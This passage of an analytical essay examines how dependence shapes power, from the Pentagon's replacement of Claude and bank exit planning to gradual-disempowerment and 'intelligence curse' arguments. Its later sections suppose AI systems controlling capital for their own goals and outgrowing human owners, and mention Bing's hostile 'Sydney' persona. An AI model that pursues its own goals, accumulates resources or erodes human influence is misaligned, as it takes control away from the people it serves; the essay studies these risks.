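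In early October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the matter who said Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. They also described it as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. In November an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said it wasn't using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work, which doesn't rule out other uses.

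If the October announcement was accurate, the removal took a little over seven months, more than five weeks longer than planned. There seems to be no public figure for its cost, which would include rebuilding parts of Maven and the working time that staff lost. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief said the change had not disrupted operations, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Both men had reasons to play down any difficulty. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the government's own AI platform, where staff can't build agents, so the comparison doesn't show that the replacement models are worse.

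The Pentagon found substitutes for Claude within months, so by Baldwin's standard it depended on Claude less than it had seemed to in February. It had unusual advantages, including several rival companies that wanted its business and the power to order its contractors to comply. Language models are also easier to replace than railway gauges because they all accept ordinary language, although teams often adjust their prompts and workflows to a particular model.

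However, the department only switched AI suppliers, replacing Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and with models such as Nvidia's Nemotron that it can run itself. Its overall dependence on AI has probably grown. The only evidence from this episode of what going without AI would be like comes from the staff who went back to Excel, and nobody seems to have measured how much slower they were.

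Civilian agencies went the other way. After a presidential order to stop using Claude, its use reportedly grew where the order didn't hold up. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the broad measures against Anthropic were illegal, though she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. A month later an appeals court let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work, but that ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains. In October Anthropic agreed to give government bodies a 40 percent discount. It says use in federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year, a figure nobody has independently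 verified, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

### Keeping a way back open

Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. A second supplier that was already certified and connected could have saved the Pentagon months. Keeping a second supplier costs money even when nothing goes wrong, because staff have to test every important task on both models and keep both up to date. It doesn't help if both suppliers fail together, or if people have lost the skills that either model replaces.

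Regular practice can preserve those skills. Park and colleagues' simulated workers had to do 40 percent of their tasks without AI to keep half their skill, which few employers would accept. Real emergency skills may need much less practice. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise CPR at different intervals. After a year, 58 percent of those who practised every month performed it excellently, compared with 26 percent of those who practised every three months and 15 percent of those who practised once a year. The sessions were short, and even an hour a month would take less than 1 percent of a full-time job.

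This result may not carry over to work that depends on judgment, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, because resuscitation is a fixed routine. An employer could find out by testing people without the tool once or twice a year. The tests would also show whether their skills were fading before anyone needed them.

Skilled people can take over from machines only if the equipment can be operated by hand. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment to manual control and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the substations still had manual switches and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. A more automated grid might have lacked both. The companies then had to run parts of their networks manually for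 months, which took far more staff.

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to plan for leaving their technology suppliers. For every service that supports a critical or important function, a bank must have a documented exit plan and test it sufficiently. Its contract must also oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. In November 2025 European regulators named 19 suppliers that they will oversee directly, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The rules are too new to know how well they work, and no large bank seems to have used such a plan to leave a major supplier in a hurry.

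The British bank TSB showed in April 2018 why testing matters. It moved its five million customers from systems rented from Lloyds, its former owner, to a new platform. TSB had planned the move for years, but up to 1.9 million people lost online access to their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The failure cost TSB £330 million that year. An independent review found that the bank had tested the platform's performance in only one of its two data centres.

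Such preparations are a kind of insurance, so their value can be estimated. If a bank has a 5 percent chance each year of losing an essential supplier, and a tested fallback would cut its loss from $40 million to $10 million, the fallback is worth up to $1.5 million a year to the bank. If the bank's customers would lose another $100 million in unpaid wages and missed payments, and the fallback would prevent most of that too, the customers would benefit more than the bank, but the bank has no reason to count their benefit. A fallback that costs $3 million a year would then save more than it costs overall, but the bank would lose money on it and probably won't have one unless a regulator requires it.

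## Who holds power when only one side is dependent

When a supplier doubles its price, a bank can refuse to pay only if it has a tested fallback. The ability to leave gives a customer power even if the customer never leaves. The same applies to workers dealing with employers, and perhaps to whole populations dealing with governments and companies that run on AI.

### Power as the other side's dependence

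Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a general theory on this idea. He objected to calling a person simply "powerful", because someone who dominates one neighbour may give in to another. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A).

B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls as alternatives become easier to get. The drawbacks of an alternative also matter, so a job in the next town frees a worker less if it means a two-hour commute. Emerson didn't give a formula for combining these factors, because he thought that was a matter for experiment.

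Money can serve as a rough measure of dependence. Suppose a warehouse worker would lose $30 a day by moving to her next-best job, and her employer would lose $50 a day by hiring the next-best applicant. She has slightly more power than her employer and can probably get out of night shifts. Then a robot comes on the market that would do her job for only $5 a day more than she costs. She would still lose $30 a day by leaving, but her employer would lose only $5. Her employer now has more power than she does, even if it never buys the robot and she is as good at her job as before.

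Emerson listed four ways to restore the balance. The weaker side can want less of what the stronger side offers, find it elsewhere, give the stronger side status that it comes to value, or join with others so that the stronger side has no alternative to dealing with them. His example of the last is organised labour. A strike works because an employer can't easily replace everyone at once. If machines could replace everyone, a strike would do the employer little harm unless the law limited the employer's use of machines.

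People can also change their values until obeying hurts less, which Emerson called "cost reduction." This makes the relationship more comfortable but doesn't change the balance of power, so people's contentment is weak evidence that they still have any power.

By Emerson's measure, people now have nearly all the power over AI, since AI systems would stop within weeks without people, while most people could manage without AI. But AI also changes the balance of power between people and the institutions that use it, and could do so long before machines can maintain themselves.

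### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they fail if they neglect people too badly. If AI took over the work, both kinds of influence would weaken, even if no AI ever disobeyed an order or tried to seize power.

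About 60 percent of American output goes to labour, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. Most people can buy things because someone needs their work. If labour's share fell towards zero, as in Restrepo's model, companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford necessities. The process can start before AI is able to do the work. If students expect AI to take over accounting, fewer will train for it, and the resulting shortage gives employers another reason to automate.

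Culture has depended on people to pass on beliefs and customs, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their accounts entered the training data of later models. Even a model from another company, Meta's Llama 3.1, adopts the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney is only a mild example of an idea that survives because machines reproduce it easily, since it did little harm and people did much of the spreading.

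Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff the administration and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this need did much to produce public education and voting rights. This dependence also limits what rulers can do, because soldiers and police can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. A government with automated surveillance and weapons might not need anyone's cooperation to stop a protest.

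### How losses in one area spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread between these systems through the same connections that might keep them in check, such as voters regulating companies or public opinion restraining governments. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more of them.

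Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government collects $10,000 a year in tax from an average worker. After AI takes the workers' jobs, the government taxes AI companies and pays each former worker $20,000 a year. The payments replace the lost wages, but former workers now depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. The government used to lose $10,000 a year when someone stopped working, and now it would save $20,000 a year by stopping her payments. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI media would gain more control over what they see and hear.

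Kulveit and colleagues describe these connections without estimating their strength, which determines how far the losses would go. Suppose that every point of economic influence people lose costs them *a* points of political influence, and every point of political influence they lose costs them *b* points of economic influence. An initial loss of one economic point then grows to

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab).

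If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total loss is 1.33 points. If both are 0.9, it is 5.3 points. If their product reaches 1, the loss keeps growing. Nobody seems to have measured *a* or *b*. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. These measures would at least show whether human influence was declining.

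Their scenario also needs AI to keep improving, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share this assumption of uninterrupted progress. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even a permanent loss of influence might not look like a disaster, because people could remain numerous and prosperous.

### What oil states suggest

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar argument about money. It argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten their rulers' hold on power. AI that replaced labour would remove the first reason and might weaken the second.

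Suppose a government spends $100,000 educating a child, which raises her lifetime earnings by $400,000. If it taxes those extra earnings at 30 percent, it collects $120,000, more than it spent. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $100,000, the government collects only $30,000. It may still run schools because voters want them or because education is good for children, but it no longer makes money by doing so.

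Drago and Laine compare this with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. These governments need only enough workers to extract the oil and get it to port. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil makes governments less accountable.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) thought that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with those of other lasting differences between countries. They therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy.

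Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that this was true only until the 1970s. Few countries produced much oil before then, and foreign companies kept most of the profits. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of producers, and at five times the rate of the larger producers.

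Andersen and Ross also criticised Haber and Menaldo's interpretation of the histories of 53 resource-reliant countries. Haber and Menaldo concluded that resources had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of them, since most had become more democratic over time. But countries without oil had moved further towards democracy over the same period, so the oil producers might have become even more democratic without it.

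The timing supports Drago and Laine's explanation, because oil seems to have mattered only once governments received the money. But many of the largest producers are Gulf monarchies, which share other traits besides oil. Menaldo later argued that bad institutions cause the problems that others blame on resources, and that oil helps weak states develop. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the effect may exist only in certain periods or places, since the United States and Canada grew rich partly from resources and stayed democratic.

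Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the tokens that AI systems process, is therefore wrong to say that most people in Oman live in abject poverty.

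In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2024) attribute such generosity largely to fear. Rulers who face a serious threat of subversion use welfare to win over the population, as Oman's did after the 1960s. This fits Emerson's theory, since the rulers didn't need their people's taxes but did need the people not to revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and suppress uprisings with drones.

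Norway is more encouraging. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per inhabitant. Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. This suggests that oil money helps dictatorships survive more than it destroys established democracies, which is reassuring for countries that are democratic before AI becomes a major source of revenue. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as soldiers, officials and nurses, and AI might eventually do those jobs too.

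### Ownership, votes and AI representatives

People could keep some power by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that owners can lose their position when an economy grows quickly, as English landowners lost theirs to industrialists. Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year, and people own 90 percent of it while AI systems control the other 10 percent for their own purposes. People spend half of their income and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 5 percent a year. The AI systems reinvest 90 percent of theirs, so their wealth grows by 9 percent. After 60 years people are nearly 19 times as rich, but their share of capital has fallen to 49 percent.

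This could not happen if people owned everything that AI systems managed. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through corporations with human owners. It argues that someone must receive the profits from automation, and that any concentration of wealth would have to be addressed through politics. But it also expects that an owner might rationally give an AI a "salary", meaning permission to use some of the company's assets for its own goals. Shares also have value only while courts and police enforce the owners' rights.

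The weight of a vote doesn't depend on how useful the voter is. A retired clerk's vote counts as much as a chip engineer's, and a politician may need both to win office. But politicians need votes only as long as officials and soldiers would remove someone who ignored an election. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue while AI systems write the laws and advise the politicians, leaving voters with less to decide. A country could try to build AI soldiers that refuse illegal orders, and they might do so more reliably than frightened conscripts. It would then have to stop the government in power from retraining them.

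Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with opposing AI systems. A delegate could read a 2,000-page bill overnight and identify the clause that affects its user's pension. But making each AI loyal to its user doesn't make the users equal. If a landlord can afford a thousand times as much computing power as his tenant, his advantage may persist or grow even if both delegates are perfectly loyal.

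People may also let their delegates decide too much. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users risked forming false beliefs or acting against their own values. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Because the study measured individual conversations, it can't show whether people are losing influence over institutions. But it describes how the two might be connected, since teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

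Owners, voters and workers will probably find it easiest to protect their standing while institutions still need them. *Position* applies this reasoning to its proposed token tax, arguing that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive. Companies would have to pay the tax, so countries that adopted it might lose business to those that didn't. The tax therefore faces the same coordination problem as giving up a technology.

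### People whom nobody needs for their work

Societies already protect many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners receive incomes and medical care, and people with severe disabilities receive support even if they will never hold a job. This counts strongly against the idea that people are safe only while they are useful.

However, most of these people have protectors who have power. Children have parents who care about them, vote and work, and most children will also become workers. Pensioners vote, often own property, and benefit from younger people's expectation that they too will grow old. If nobody's work were needed, everyone would rely more on votes, property and the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

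Supporting people out of goodwill would at least become cheaper relative to output as the economy grew. Paying eight billion people $20,000 a year each would cost $160 trillion, more than the world's current annual output of roughly $120 trillion. The same payments would cost 13 percent of output if it grew tenfold and 1.3 percent if it grew a hundredfold. Drago and Laine worry that a country that paid its people such an income would fall behind its rivals. That fear is reasonable at 13 percent but much weaker at 1.3 percent, provided AI hasn't driven up the price of food and land so far that $20,000 no longer covers them.

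Still, whoever pays can usually reduce the payments. Alaska gives residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut it from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans lost half the money that year despite having votes, courts and a free press, but they received the rest even though the state didn't need them to produce the oil.

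### Being needed without being free

European history suggests that even if AI always needs humans for something, this will not protect them, as some people hope it will. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, English workers were scarce, and their real wages roughly doubled within about a century. Labour was scarce in Poland and Russia too, but over the following centuries landlords there secured laws that tied peasants to the land. English workers could often leave for a better employer despite laws meant to stop them, while Polish and Russian peasants increasingly could not, so their lords' need for labour gave the lords a reason to hold them.

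Emerson's equation can explain both outcomes, but only if dependence includes the fear of punishment. A lord who would lose his harvest without his peasants depends heavily on them, but they depend on him even more if he can beat or evict them.

The number of people who can do the work also matters. Suppose an AI-run industry has 1,000 jobs that only humans can do, and 5,000 people are qualified. More than 4,000 of them would have to refuse before any job went unfilled, so none of them has much power alone. If only 1,000 people are qualified, each refusal leaves a job empty. Those workers might become very rich, but the industry would have a strong reason to train replacements or stop the workers from leaving.

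The Soviet Union imprisoned some of its best engineers and kept them working. The police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he designed the Tu-2 bomber in a prison workshop with other arrested specialists. The state needed his skill badly enough to give him a design team, but it could use that skill while keeping him prisoner.
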